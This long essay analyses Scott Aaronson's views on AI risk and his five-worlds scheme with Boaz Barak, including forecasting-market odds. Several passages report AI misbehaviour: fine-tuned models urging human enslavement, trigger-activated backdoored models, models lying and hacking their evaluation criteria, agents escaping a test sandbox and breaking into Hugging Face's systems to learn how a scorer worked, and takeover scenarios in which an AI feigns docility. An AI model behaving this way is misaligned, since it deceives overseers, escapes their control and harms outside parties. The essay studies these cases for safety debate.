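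Gradual progress is the stronger of Aaronson's two reasons for hope, because it would protect people even if he were wrong about goals, provided they acted on the warnings. But he knew that models sometimes gain an ability quite suddenly as they grow, and he admitted that they could jump abruptly to a dangerous level.

Aaronson told Filan what would frighten him. One sign would be an AI that deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. Another would be a measurable skill on which scores were climbing toward a level that people had already agreed was dangerous. He suggested mathematics as one such skill, because people can recognise a correct proof even when they could never have found it. If a simple extrapolation of the scores reached the dangerous level, he would join the people calling for a halt.

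### An experiment with insecure code

Data bearing on the argument came in February 2025, when Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models, on only 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

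In an example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, and the model replied that AIs are superior to humans, should enslave them and should rule the world. According to the abstract that Willison (2025) reproduced, the team found the effect in several models, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

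In a control experiment, the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same faulty code but did not turn nasty elsewhere. This suggests that the change came from training on code that looked like the work of somebody who meant harm, not from the bad code alone.

In his post *The Evil Vector* the following week, Aaronson called this the most surprising and important discovery so far in AI alignment. People new to the subject often suggest that we could just tell an intelligent AI to be good and it would know what we mean. Specialists had repeatedly explained why this wouldn't work, but now it seemed that it sort of did. The model behaved as if it had a single internal slider from good to evil, so pushing it in one domain changed its conduct in all the others. According to Aaronson, even Yudkowsky said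 this was possibly the best alignment news he had heard all year, though he went on to explain why everyone would still die. The team had asked AI experts beforehand how surprising various results would be, and they rated this one extremely surprising.

Soligo (2025) later found something very like the slider in a 14-billion-parameter language model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Soligo compared the model's activations when it gave misaligned answers with those when it gave aligned ones, and the difference was a list of 5,120 numbers. Adding this list to a well-behaved model's activations made the model behave badly, and removing it from a misaligned model's activations made that model behave well again.

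The slider also doesn't seem to be a by-product of the training that makes chatbots polite. A commenter under Aaronson's post suspected that the fine-tuning had merely reversed that training. But Owain Evans, one of the team, reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that base models, which never had that training, show the same effect and behave even worse when tested in the same way.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, read the result differently, calling the models "antinormative" because they did whatever would sound most evil, with no strategy behind it. Aaronson similarly worried that the models had learned only the difference between playing good characters and playing evil ones. He also cautioned that they were picking up what people generally regard as good, and might go catastrophically wrong in a situation unlike anything in their training data. Another commenter,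 Dave Doty, pointed out that the team had shown only half of what Aaronson claimed. Training a model to do harm in one domain made it worse in others, but nobody had yet shown that training it to do good in one domain makes it better everywhere.

I think the study favours Aaronson on one question and Yudkowsky on a more important one. It supports Aaronson's guess that AIs which learn from human writing acquire a broad idea of good and evil, so their values are not a random draw from all possible values. But he had also argued that such knowledge tends to improve a mind's goals, and in this study it did not. The fine-tuned model had learned from the same texts as the original, including moral philosophy, yet training on 6,000 snippets of bad code was enough to make it recommend slavery. If anyone can make a model good or evil without removing what it knows, then knowledge and goals are close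 to orthogonal in practice.

The team also trained models that seemed normal and misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. This result counts against the hope, voiced by another of Aaronson's commenters, that it might be hard to hide bad behaviour inside a model that looks good.

### The debate with Soares

About three months after the post on the evil vector, Aaronson discussed a draft of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a post of the same name. He announced that he and Soares would debate the orthogonality thesis that weekend at LessOnline, a conference for rationalist bloggers in Berkeley. The day before the debate, he defined the thesis in human terms as the belief that having a PhD makes you no less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of strong forms of the thesis but thought it was a huge question without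 an obvious answer. This was a softer position than in 2023, when he rejected the practical version outright.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in the book that training doesn't reliably give a mind the goals its trainers intended. For example, evolution shaped people to like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but people later invented sweeteners with no calories. A commenter had used a similar example against orthogonality in 2023, noting that humans can choose celibacy even though natural selection favours those who reproduce.

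These facts can support both sides. Aaronson is encouraged that intelligent creatures can rise above the crude purposes that produced them. But people would shape AI as evolution shaped humans. If clever minds tend to outgrow whatever purpose shaped them, a superintelligence may outgrow the purpose of being good to humans. Aaronson's argument requires it to move toward values that people would endorse, and he has seen only human minds do that.

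By then Aaronson had conceded a good deal outside the question of goals, including that language models had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and had hacked the criteria their makers used to judge them, as Yudkowsky had warned decades earlier. He still didn't know whether goals were orthogonal to abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He also doubted the book's scenario in which the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the Earth within hours or days. A large part of him objected that there must be practical bottlenecks. Evgenii, a commenter, complained that every such scenario depends at some point on an AI that might as well be magic.

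The second doubt, about how AI could kill everyone, would remain even if Soares had won the debate. But it is weaker than it looks, because an AI that controlled infrastructure and weapons could do enormous harm without nanotechnology. Aaronson said in the comments that he couldn't rule out AI agents taking charge of both within two years, though that timescale seemed aggressive to him.

Aaronson's advice changed more than his theory. In 2023 he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He was later convinced that governments had to approach AI more carefully, and that citizens should pressure them if they didn't. He thought that readers who agreed with only a quarter of the book would conclude the same.

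### The warning signs of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August Aaronson wrote that AIs were now breaking out of their testing environments and hacking into servers, as people had once ridiculed the rationalists for predicting. He saw some good news in the AIs having so far done this only to cheat on tests that people had given them, not to pursue strange goals of their own. Nobody had died. He hoped the world would take this warning more seriously than earlier ones, and he doubted that 2026 would be humanity's last year.

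Later that month METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, concluded from its own investigation that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This mostly supports Aaronson, since the agents' apparent interest was in the test, which is very different from a goal like making paperclips. But their makers had not asked them to break into another company's computers to find out how a score was calculated, and any good chatbot of 2026 can explain why that is wrong. So this was a small case of what Aaronson had thought unlikely in 2023, a capable system that understands morality and pursues an unwanted aim regardless. It also fits his Reform view that a visible and limited failure would come well before any catastrophe.

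Mathematics, the other alarm he had suggested to Filan, also went off. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September an OpenAI model appeared to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The solution covers the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. It built on work by human mathematicians, some of whom dispute OpenAI's account of events.

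In the essay of 15 September, Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him said they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and when AIs solved major mathematical problems. He thought these signs had now appeared. He described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, honestly updated, and expressed it as a scream of over a hundred capital As. He thought that the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding, had already begun, though very unevenly, and he compared believing in it now to accepting Jesus after he has returned on a gleaming cloud.

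One item on the old sceptics' list, AIs with strange goals, is still missing. Aaronson himself wrote in his August post that there hadn't been any. The mathematics also isn't quite the alarm he had described to Filan, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what level of mathematical skill would count as dangerous.

The mathematical results show that AI is becoming extremely capable. Aaronson in 2023 and Yudkowsky would both have expected such results from an emerging superintelligence, whether it turned out wise or murderous, so the results hardly help to decide between the two. But they make it much less likely that AI will stall at the level of a useful tool. If Aaronson had kept his old view of AI's goals and raised only the odds that such a superintelligence arrives, his 2% estimate would have to rise. He gave no new figure in the essay. He wrote that the future was still enormously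 uncertain and would depend on whether people managed to direct AI's power toward human flourishing.

He also saw the trade-off behind the 2% differently. In 2023 he had been willing to run some risk of catastrophe to learn the answers to the greatest questions, including P versus NP. In the August post he asked himself whether he would even want those answers if getting them meant the end of mathematics as something people do and teach their children. In May, after watching Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's team studying the inner workings of AI models, speak beside Pope Leo, he had already stopped relying on superhuman minds to become good by themselves. He wrote that if he was soon to share the Earth with beings that could solve quantum gravity in 30 seconds, he hoped Olah would understand them well enough "to cause them to be nice".

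## The five worlds of Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak

Aaronson's 2% estimate covers only the futures in which everyone dies. A month after publishing it, he and Boaz Barak classified the other futures too, without assigning probabilities. They modeled their scheme on one from a paper that most complexity theorists know. Differences between the two schemes explain much of what critics disliked about the newer one.

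### Impagliazzo's model

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard the problems in NP are. He illustrated them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy supposedly added the numbers from 1 to 100 in moments. In Impagliazzo's sequel, Gauss's teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss will fail to solve in front of the class but whose answer Grouse can show afterwards.

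- Algorithmica: P equals NP, or near enough, so Gauss can quickly solve any problem whose answer Grouse could demonstrate.
- Heuristica: hard problems exist but are hard to find, so Grouse might need a week to come up with one that would hold Gauss up for a day.
- Pessiland: Grouse can easily find problems that defeat Gauss, but none to which he knows the answer himself.
- Minicrypt: Grouse can make hard problems together with their answers, using one-way functions (calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo), but strangers cannot agree on a secret over a line that others can tap.
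- Cryptomania: strangers can do that too, so Grouse and a favourite pupil could agree aloud in class on a problem that both of them can solve and Gauss cannot.

Impagliazzo thought Pessiland was the worst of the five worlds because its hard problems are useless, even for keeping secrets. He thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, though nobody has proved that we live there.

The worlds exclude one another because a chain of yes-or-no questions defines them. Are some NP problems hard? If so, can we easily find hard examples? If so, can we create them along with their solutions? If so, can strangers agree on a secret in public? The first "no" determines which world we live in, and four yeses put us in Cryptomania. The answers are mathematical facts, so no invention or law can move us from one world to another. A lecturer at MIT told students that we live in exactly one of the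 five and don't know which.

Impagliazzo called this claim informal. For example, he didn't specify the kind of computer, and he ignored the possibility that an algorithm is fast for inputs of some sizes and slow for others. But a researcher can still assume one of his worlds, work out what follows, and know roughly what sort of proof would confirm it. A fast algorithm for any one of the hardest NP problems, for instance, would confirm Algorithmica.

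Barak had long admired the paper. One of his comments prompted *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post on a complexity theory blog. In 2009 he helped organise a workshop on the five worlds, where Aaronson met his future wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz.

### Three questions about AI

In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak joked that AI still lagged behind the theoretical computer science of the 1990s because nobody had written an essay giving whimsical names to its five possible worlds. Their scheme is a tree that divides outcomes first by whether AI fizzles, then, if it doesn't, by whether civilization recognizably continues, and, in either case, by whether the result is good or bad.

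| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilization recognizably continue? | Result | Regulation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Yes | Mild either way | Matters little |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Good | Spread power, test products, thwart misuse |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Bad | The same rules, to prevent it |
| Singularia | No | No | Good | None, except perhaps to speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Bad | Only a worldwide halt backed by force |

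In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. AI still takes over some jobs and makes people more productive, but it disappoints, as nuclear power did. This could happen if the data and computing that AI needs rise steeply with its reliability, so that people remain the better and more energy-efficient workers in most jobs. In the comments, Aaronson suggested that data might be the bottleneck, since companies were already training on nearly the whole public internet, though he knew people who thought a fizzle too unlikely to include among the five worlds. LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle*, an entry on the rationalist forum, defines the scenario more precisely as one in which AI's overall effect stays smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer revolution.

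Futurama is named after a cartoon series set a thousand years from now, in a society that Aaronson thought was much like ours apart from the robots. In this world, AI has as large an effect as the industrial revolution. It does many experts' jobs for a fraction of the cost and proves hard theorems, but it remains a tool. People get used to it, as they got used to losing to computers at chess. Most of the harm comes from human carelessness or malice, although engineers might have to treat some very complex systems as possible adversaries and limit in advance the damage they could do.

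AI-Dystopia has the same technology as Futurama, but companies and governments use it to watch everyone. A tiny elite grows rich while masses of people lose their jobs, and rulers no longer need human subordinates, who might have refused an order. Because the same technology could lead to either world, regulation could determine which one results. Aaronson and Barak wanted antitrust and open-science rules to keep a few companies or governments from holding all the power. They also suggested trials before mass release, as for medicines. They compared AI to cryptography, which most academic experts think ordinary citizens should be free to use even though criminals use it too.

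In the last two worlds, AI no longer needs people to supply its data, hardware or energy. It improves itself, does its own science and pursues goals in the physical world, and it is to us as we are to *Homo erectus*. In Singularia it treats us as a benevolent god would and gives us unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse it is hostile to human existence, or so indifferent that we die out as a by-product. Aaronson and Barak left open whether an AI would be kind because it was carefully designed or merely because it came from us.

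### Why they gave no probabilities

Aaronson and Barak said they would not assign probabilities to the five worlds. They described extreme cases to make people's assumptions explicit, and they accepted that the real future might be a mixture of them or something else.

The commenter lewikee worried that readers who see five options and no numbers will assume 20% each, which he thought badly misleading because Paperclipalypse was far more likely than Singularia without a lot of work on alignment. Aaronson replied that this follows only if we picture a superintelligence as a random draw from all possible ones. He said complexity theorists know how misleading that picture can be, because a random function has many properties that almost none of the functions they care about share. AIs that descend from the ones people build might be just as untypical, in which case we don't know which outcome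 is likelier. Aaronson said he kept switching between a fairly optimistic view and Yudkowsky's, as people do with the duck-rabbit drawing. This answers lewikee, but it is hard to reconcile with a 2% chance of extinction, as dankane had pointed out when Aaronson said much the same in March.

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus offered to let the public bet on the scheme if Aaronson, Barak and perhaps Moshkovitz would vote at a set date on which world had arrived. Barak doubted that Metaculus would outlive recognizable civilization, and Aaronson declined. Others estimated the odds of each world without their help, for example in Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Barak suggested that economic growth might show whether AI had fizzled, transformed the economy or left the old one behind altogether. But growth couldn't distinguish Futurama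 from AI-Dystopia, since an economy can grow just as fast when all the gains go to a tiny elite.

### "For methodological reasons alone"

Aaronson and Barak ended with an argument about priorities. They considered a scenario in which almost anyone will soon be able to spend a few billion dollars on an AI that improves itself until it can destroy the world, without needing the exotic materials that a bomb requires. In that case, ordinary regulation could delay the catastrophe by perhaps a few years, and only a worldwide agreement to stop, enforced by armies, might prevent it. They concluded that, however likely this scenario is, one might want to focus more on the others "for methodological reasons alone".

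The reasoning resembles triage, in which doctors pass over patients they cannot save. If nothing would help, the probability of Paperclipalypse is irrelevant to anyone deciding what to do, and even a person who puts it at 90% should work on the other 10%. But two things mentioned in the argument would help, a worldwide halt and a delay, so the probability does matter. Military enforcement would be an outrageous way to avoid a 0.1% risk, but many people would accept it if the risk were 50%.

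The delay is worth more than they allowed. A commenter called Bruno compared it to giving a terminally ill patient a few extra years. Three more years for 8 billion people is 24 billion years of life. Even if Paperclipalypse has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected gain is 480 million years, or about three weeks per person. But slowing AI down would also postpone its cures and wealth in Futurama and Singularia, and that loss could easily exceed three weeks per person. The argument was supposed to work without estimates of how likely each world is, but weighing these gains and losses requires them.

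A delay would also give safety researchers, including Aaronson, time to make Singularia more likely. In May 2023, in the comments on *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, he wrote that nobody should dismiss extinction by AI just because it had never happened. He called for radical uncertainty and for "urgently doing more research", which is hard to reconcile with focusing on the other worlds.

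The claim that ordinary rules are futile also depends on the most sudden version of the disaster. In what Aaronson and Barak call the canonical story, the AI pretends to be a docile tool, then plans everyone's death in milliseconds, with no smaller disaster beforehand. But Paperclipalypse also includes extinction by a superintelligence that first blundered and lied unconvincingly for years. Aaronson told Filan that he found such gradual progress more plausible, and governments could respond to early failures with ordinary laws. The cost of AI would also help governments, because few organisations can spend billions of dollars on one system, and much of the money would go on specialised chips, which are hard to buy in secret.

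Rules written for the mild worlds can also do harm in the others. The commenter Jisk argued that antitrust law and open science would guarantee a race in which several almost-level companies each cut back on safety checks to get ahead. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite rules, such as more openness to avert AI-Dystopia or less to avert Paperclipalypse. He took this as a reason to regulate slowly and cautiously while learning more. Barak expected politicians to think mainly about economic competitiveness and jobs, then about visible discrimination and disinformation, and far less about everything else.

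### Outcomes or worlds?

Daniel Paleka made the best general criticism in the comments, which was that Aaronson and Barak had classified outcomes rather than worlds. Two worlds could be identical until one person makes a single decision, and then end up in different categories. The categories look well separated only because the examples are far apart. He thought people needed a classification of worlds that would help them make decisions, and that this one didn't.

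He is right about the last question in the tree. Nobody can change which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in, so it makes sense to assume one and plan accordingly. But planning is supposed to affect whether AI ends well, so it makes no sense to assume AI-Dystopia and then decide what to do. The first two questions are closer to Impagliazzo's. Whether AI can improve itself without human data or hardware is largely a fact about technology, and policy should depend on it. By that standard there are three worlds here, two of which have a good ending and a bad one. Even these three are less fixed than Impagliazzo's, since a government could bring about a fizzle by banning AI, and Aaronson and Barak accepted that humanity could move from one world to another.

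That possibility makes it harder to say which world we are in. A commenter called jonathan thought of the worlds as phases of low, medium and high capability, and thought we would probably pass through all of them unless we decided to stop. People in the early years of Paperclipalypse would also think they were in Futurama, because the AI would pretend to be a tool. When someone asked which world 2023 belonged to, Aaronson found the question hard, because he and Barak had defined the worlds by how they differ from the present. He answered that the present was by definition closest to AI-Fizzle.

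Planners can avoid some of this trouble by starting with causes. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) first identified the parameters that shape the AI transition, then built five scenarios for policymakers. One possibility they explored is that capabilities plateau. Policymakers can track such a parameter over time, but they can't observe whether everything will turn out well.

### Yudkowsky and Barak on strong goals

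Yudkowsky objected in the comments to Aaronson and Barak's description of doom, in which AI systems might have a strong but weirdly specific goal, such as making paperclips. He repeated a point he had made to Aaronson in March, that doom doesn't require such a goal. In his view, a mind could end up with thousands of little desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy and the rest requiring all the nearby galaxies, and the future it liked best might contain no happy humans. He compared the usual description to a dog in a burning house reassuring itself that the fire is unlikely to come from exactly 12.7 degrees north. He explained that paperclips stood for any future that would seem worthless to us even on the most generous view of what has value.

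Barak replied that the single goal was only the standard picture, and that a thousand strong goals, meaning goals that require using up the galaxies, amount to much the same thing. He thought humanity could not name even one such goal today, and that most people would recoil from any aim, however noble, that used up all the Earth's resources. He argued that people have learned the hard way to preserve species, and saw no reason why AIs would not.

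Barak guessed at two reasons Yudkowsky might have and rejected both. The first was that AI systems come out of optimisation, which pushes a single score as high as possible. Barak answered that training on one narrow score, such as how well a model predicts the next word, produces many other abilities that people care about. The second was that a superintelligence might foresee the future well enough to know it would never need humans. Barak thought the future too uncertain for that, even for a superintelligence, so a mind that planned to last would be careful, as Harvard is with an endowment it hopes to keep for centuries.

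But Yudkowsky had already given a counterexample to Barak's claim about human goals. In the same comment, he wrote that he wanted to fill all the available galaxies with intelligent life that knows happiness and empathy. Most people may not share that ambition, but as Jisk replied to Barak, one unlimited goal among many modest ones is enough to use up everything. Jisk added that if nobody chooses a mind's goals, chance virtually guarantees that a few will be strong.

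Jisk's conclusion depends heavily on the chance that any given goal is unlimited, which nobody knows. If a mind has 1,000 goals and each independently has a 1% chance of being unlimited, the chance that all of them are modest is about 1 in 23,000. If each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance that all of them are modest is about 99%. The goals also wouldn't be independent if, as the experiments on insecure code suggest, a model trained on human writing acquires something like a single tendency to be good or bad.

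Barak's argument from caution has a different weakness. Caution gives an AI a reason to preserve humans, but a much weaker reason to leave them in charge. A commenter called Paul noted that an AI could keep people in small zoos, or store their DNA, and remain in complete control. Free humans might build a rival AI. Barak compared us to *Homo erectus* surviving on an island, and thought we would not destroy them. We probably wouldn't, but we wouldn't let them govern the rest of the world either. If Barak is right, humanity avoids Paperclipalypse but ends up in a future that isn't in the tree.

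### People with no world of their own

In that future, AI is in charge and people survive without power, in some condition worse than Singularia and better than death. The scheme has a large gap here, because Paperclipalypse requires extinction, Singularia requires benevolence, and AI-Dystopia requires a civilization that people would still recognise, with a human elite at the top. Ines, the invented forecaster, gave 20% to a takeover that people survive, and she would have to assign it to a world that doesn't match. Paul Christiano also counts takeover separately from mass death.

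Some commenters suggested worse outcomes to fill the gap. One, Christopher, proposed a "Suffocalypse", in which developers make an AI care enough about people to keep them alive but not enough to treat them well. He also imagined dystopias that benefit no human, such as a police state that runs itself after the dictator dies without an heir, or companies that own one another in a loop with no human shareholders in control. Another commenter, Nikola, pointed to the physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve futures, including one in which an all-powerful AI keeps a few people as if in a zoo.

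*Which AI future will we get?*, a prediction market on the site Manifold, uses the five-worlds scheme. Under its rules, the organiser picks the closest world if none of the five applies, so traders are partly betting on how he would classify a future that doesn't fit the scheme.

John Preskill, a physicist and a leader in quantum computing research, asked about the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson named it Cyborgia and said it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you think life as a cyborg is heaven, hell or neither. This leaves the tree unchanged, but makes Cyborgia's branch a matter of taste. It also doesn't account for the possibility that humans and AIs would no longer be separate if they merged, while the right side of the tree is about how AIs treat us.

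Malcolm S, another commenter, wanted the scheme to include a world that changes enormously in both good and bad ways, as in *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson. Aaronson pointed out that the post allows for a future that some people call Futurama and others AI-Dystopia. Malcolm replied that this covers only moderate change, and suggested plotting the worlds on two axes, how much changes and how good the change is. On that plot, Singularia and Paperclipalypse are at opposite extremes, with nothing between them. Morris's (2026) *VET* framework for analysing what people say about AI likewise treats valence (how good or bad) as a separate dimension, alongside effectiveness and trajectory. The tree's second question has no sharp answer if, as Aaronson suggested to another commenter, the worlds are points on a continuum and a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively a Singularia.

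### Two hard cases

Suppose two states put AI systems in command of their weapons, each side's systems do exactly what their owners ask, and the resulting war kills everyone. The tree classifies this outcome as Paperclipalypse, because AI hasn't fizzled, civilization hasn't continued and the result is bad. But the AIs in Paperclipalypse are an independent species that is hostile or indifferent to us, while the AIs in this war were obedient tools, as in Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

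Aaronson would probably have accepted the mismatch. When a commenter, Ilya Zakharevich, described an AI that destroys humanity and itself through short-sightedness or reckless gambling, Aaronson called this a variant of Paperclipalypse. Zakharevich objected that controlling such an AI is a different problem, and the war shows why he was right. States could make such a war much less likely through ordinary arms control, by agreeing that only people may decide to launch. Anyone who classified the war as Paperclipalypse and then followed Aaronson and Barak's argument would neglect a danger that such measures can reduce.

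The other hard case is a future Aaronson would welcome. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a later talk to students at MIT, he imagined a single superintelligent AI that provides for everyone's material needs. People would be free to do almost anything except harm others, curtail their freedom or build a bad AI that could overthrow this one. He agreed that something would be lost, because humans would no longer be needed to run civilization or discover scientific truths. But he said that most people already find meaning in things like family, music and food, and that he "would accept it in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives.

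In the tree this is clearly Singularia. It is also a permanent loss of human control. If the AI took power against people's wishes, it would be an AI takeover, even if the AI ruled kindly afterwards. Someone who thinks self-government is an essential part of humanity's prospects would also call it an existential catastrophe. So two people could agree on every detail of what would happen, yet one could include this future in their p(doom) while the other hoped for it.

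A commenter called fred thought that dogs had already aligned a much smarter species with their own interests, as we are trying to do with AI, but had turned from wolves into chihuahuas in the process. Aaronson was delighted, and imagined a future master who would take him for walks through virtual worlds and give him quantum complexity problems of just the right difficulty to fetch.

Whether life under Aaronson's singleton is good may depend on whether people agreed to it and whether they could change their minds, which the tree leaves out. The people alive at the time might vote for the AI, but their descendants would have no vote. The AI might also have slightly wrong values, for example about how many children people may have. In Futurama a later government could repeal a bad rule about this, but under the singleton people could only hope that the AI came to see its mistake.

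## What forecasting platforms put on the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak gave no odds for their five worlds. In January 2024, Metaculus began asking the public which world will have come about by 1 January 2050. Forecasters divide 100% among the options, and the site combines their answers.

Two markets on Manifold cover the same five worlds but run until 2150. Manifold's users trade with play money called mana. A share in a world pays 1 mana if that world comes about and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.07 mana implies a 7% chance. Manifold's moderators will decide the result of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, and the creator of *Which AI future will we get?* will decide that market's result.

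| World | Metaculus, to 2050 | Manifold, moderators decide, to 2150 | Manifold, organiser decides, to 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| Participants | 230 | 77 | 69 |

The three groups roughly agree on Futurama. On Paperclipalypse, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest.

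### Deadlines and judges

Singularia may be higher in the moderators' market (38%) than on Metaculus (20%) because the market's 2150 deadline gives superintelligent AI a century longer to appear than Metaculus's 2050 deadline. But the later deadline can't explain why Paperclipalypse is lower in the market, at 7%, which is less than half the Metaculus figure. If humanity is extinct by 2050, it will still be extinct in 2150, so anyone who answered both questions consistently would give the later date at least as high a figure. Either the participants disagree, or something other than their beliefs affects the numbers.

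The deadline also can't explain the gap between the two Manifold markets, since both end in 2150, but their rules differ. The organiser of *Which AI future will we get?* plans to be guided by the market's own probabilities unless they seem mistaken or manipulated, so traders are betting partly on what other traders will believe at the end. The organiser admits that the market is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. In an unclear case it may pay out on a mixture, for example 0.6 mana for each share in Futurama and 0.4 for each share in AI-Dystopia.

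Unclear cases seem likely, because the traders don't agree on what the categories mean. One asked where the "great harm" of AI-Dystopia lies on a scale from a super-TikTok to a close call with extinction. Another user replied with examples written by ChatGPT, which ranged from mass unemployment to bioweapons that target people by their genes. Someone in the moderators' market asked whether a world war that stopped AI research would count as AI-Fizzle. Someone also joked that if AI-Dystopia arrives, the market "will be forced to resolve as singularia". The concern is fair for any market whose judge has to live in the world he is judging, since a regime that watched everyone would be unlikely to let a website declare it a dystopia.

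### A few people can move the price

The Manifold markets are also very small. Total trading in the moderators' market had reached 9,931 mana by December 2025, about ten times the 1,000 mana that Manifold gives each new user. One trader's purchase of 2,000 mana made up a fifth of that total. Between April and December 2025, four more people joined and total trading rose by only 137 mana, yet the probability of Futurama rose from 30% to 36% and that of Singularia fell from 43% to 38%. Paperclipalypse stayed at 7%.

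The organiser's market has been much less stable. As the number of traders grew, Paperclipalypse first fell and then more than tripled:

| Traders | Total traded (mana) | AI-Fizzle | AI-Dystopia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2,655 | 5% | 31% | 22% |
| 51 | 3,275 | 20% | 9% | 16% |
| 55 | 3,626 | 0.7% | 18% | 9% |
| 69 | 5,804 | 6% | 9% | 30% |

Between the second and third rows, AI-Fizzle fell from 20% to 0.7% on 351 mana of trading. It is hard to think of any AI news that would make a fizzle almost thirty times less likely. A trader later bought 4 mana's worth, complaining that 1.2% was far too low because nobody should be that sure of their view of the world. The 30% for Paperclipalypse is the latest figure, but swings like these make it weak evidence of what even these 69 people think.

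Metaculus's forecasts also changed sharply. With 195 forecasters, AI-Fizzle was at 29.5% and Paperclipalypse at 7.7%. With 220, they were at 12% and 18.1%. If the site simply averages the answers, the 25 newcomers can't have caused this alone, because even if all of them had put AI-Fizzle at zero, the average would have fallen only to about 26%. Either many of the earlier forecasters changed their answers, or the site gives recent answers more weight. In both cases, the lower AI-Fizzle figure probably reflects a real change of opinion among the people paying attention, and AI's progress since January 2024 would be a good reason for it. Both figures barely changed with the next ten forecasters.

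### Collecting on the end of the world

A trader who correctly bets on Paperclipalypse can't collect the winnings, because the trader would be dead and nobody would be left to settle the market. One user commented "you can't collect if you're dead" on Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a market that Yudkowsky set up.

The share is therefore worthless to anyone who keeps it to the end, however likely extinction is. A bet against Paperclipalypse wins in every future where anyone survives to collect. Even a trader who thought extinction was 90% likely would have reason to bet against it at any price above zero. If enough people traded this way, the price would fall to zero even if they all still expected extinction.

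This hasn't happened, mostly because the bets take so long to pay out. At a price of 30%, betting against Paperclipalypse costs 0.70 mana and pays 1 mana in 2150, a return of about 0.3% a year over 124 years. The creator of the moderators' market conceded that both 2050 and 2150 are too far off for anyone betting for profit.

The same problem lets prices in the two Manifold markets differ. At the latest prices, someone could buy Paperclipalypse for 0.07 in the moderators' market and bet against it for 0.70 in the organiser's. If the two markets settle the same way, the 0.77 mana would become 1 mana whatever happened, short of extinction. Traders in an ordinary market would make this trade until the prices met, but here it earns about 0.2% a year. A commenter pointed out the duplication for those who care "about arbitrage in 120 years".

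The only remaining reasons to buy a share in Paperclipalypse are to register an opinion, which costs little when the money isn't real, and to resell the share later at a higher price. When a user of the moderators' market asked what the point of betting was, another answered "belief the perceived probability will increase in the future". A trader with that motive only has to predict what later traders will pay, and doesn't need a view about extinction.

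Metaculus has no shares, but it scores its thousands of forecasters, according to its *FAQ*, and scoring creates a milder version of the problem. Forecasters score higher the more probability they gave to whatever happened. Nobody would be alive to be scored after Paperclipalypse, so probability placed on it earns no points. Someone who agreed with the Metaculus figures and cared only about points would spread the 16.5% on Paperclipalypse proportionally across the other four worlds, which would raise Futurama from 27.1% to about 32.5%. Most forecasters evidently don't do this, or Paperclipalypse wouldn't be at 16.5%. If the incentive has any effect, it lowers that figure a little.

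People who want to bet seriously on extinction can get round the problem by having the sceptic pay first. A sceptic gives a pessimist $100 in 2026, and the pessimist pays back an agreed sum in 2050 if humanity still exists. That sum has to be larger than an ordinary loan would require, or the bet is no different from borrowing. At 3% interest, $100 grows to about $203 in 24 years. A pessimist who puts extinction by 2050 at 20% sees an 80% chance of having to repay, and so would break even by promising about $254. Agreeing to such terms shows a pessimist's belief in a way that a price on Manifold can't, though the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay.

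### The pull toward equal shares

When the five worlds first appeared, the commenter lewikee worried that readers would assign each a 20% probability. Psychologists call the general tendency *partition dependence*, in which the probability people give an event depends on how the possibilities are divided.

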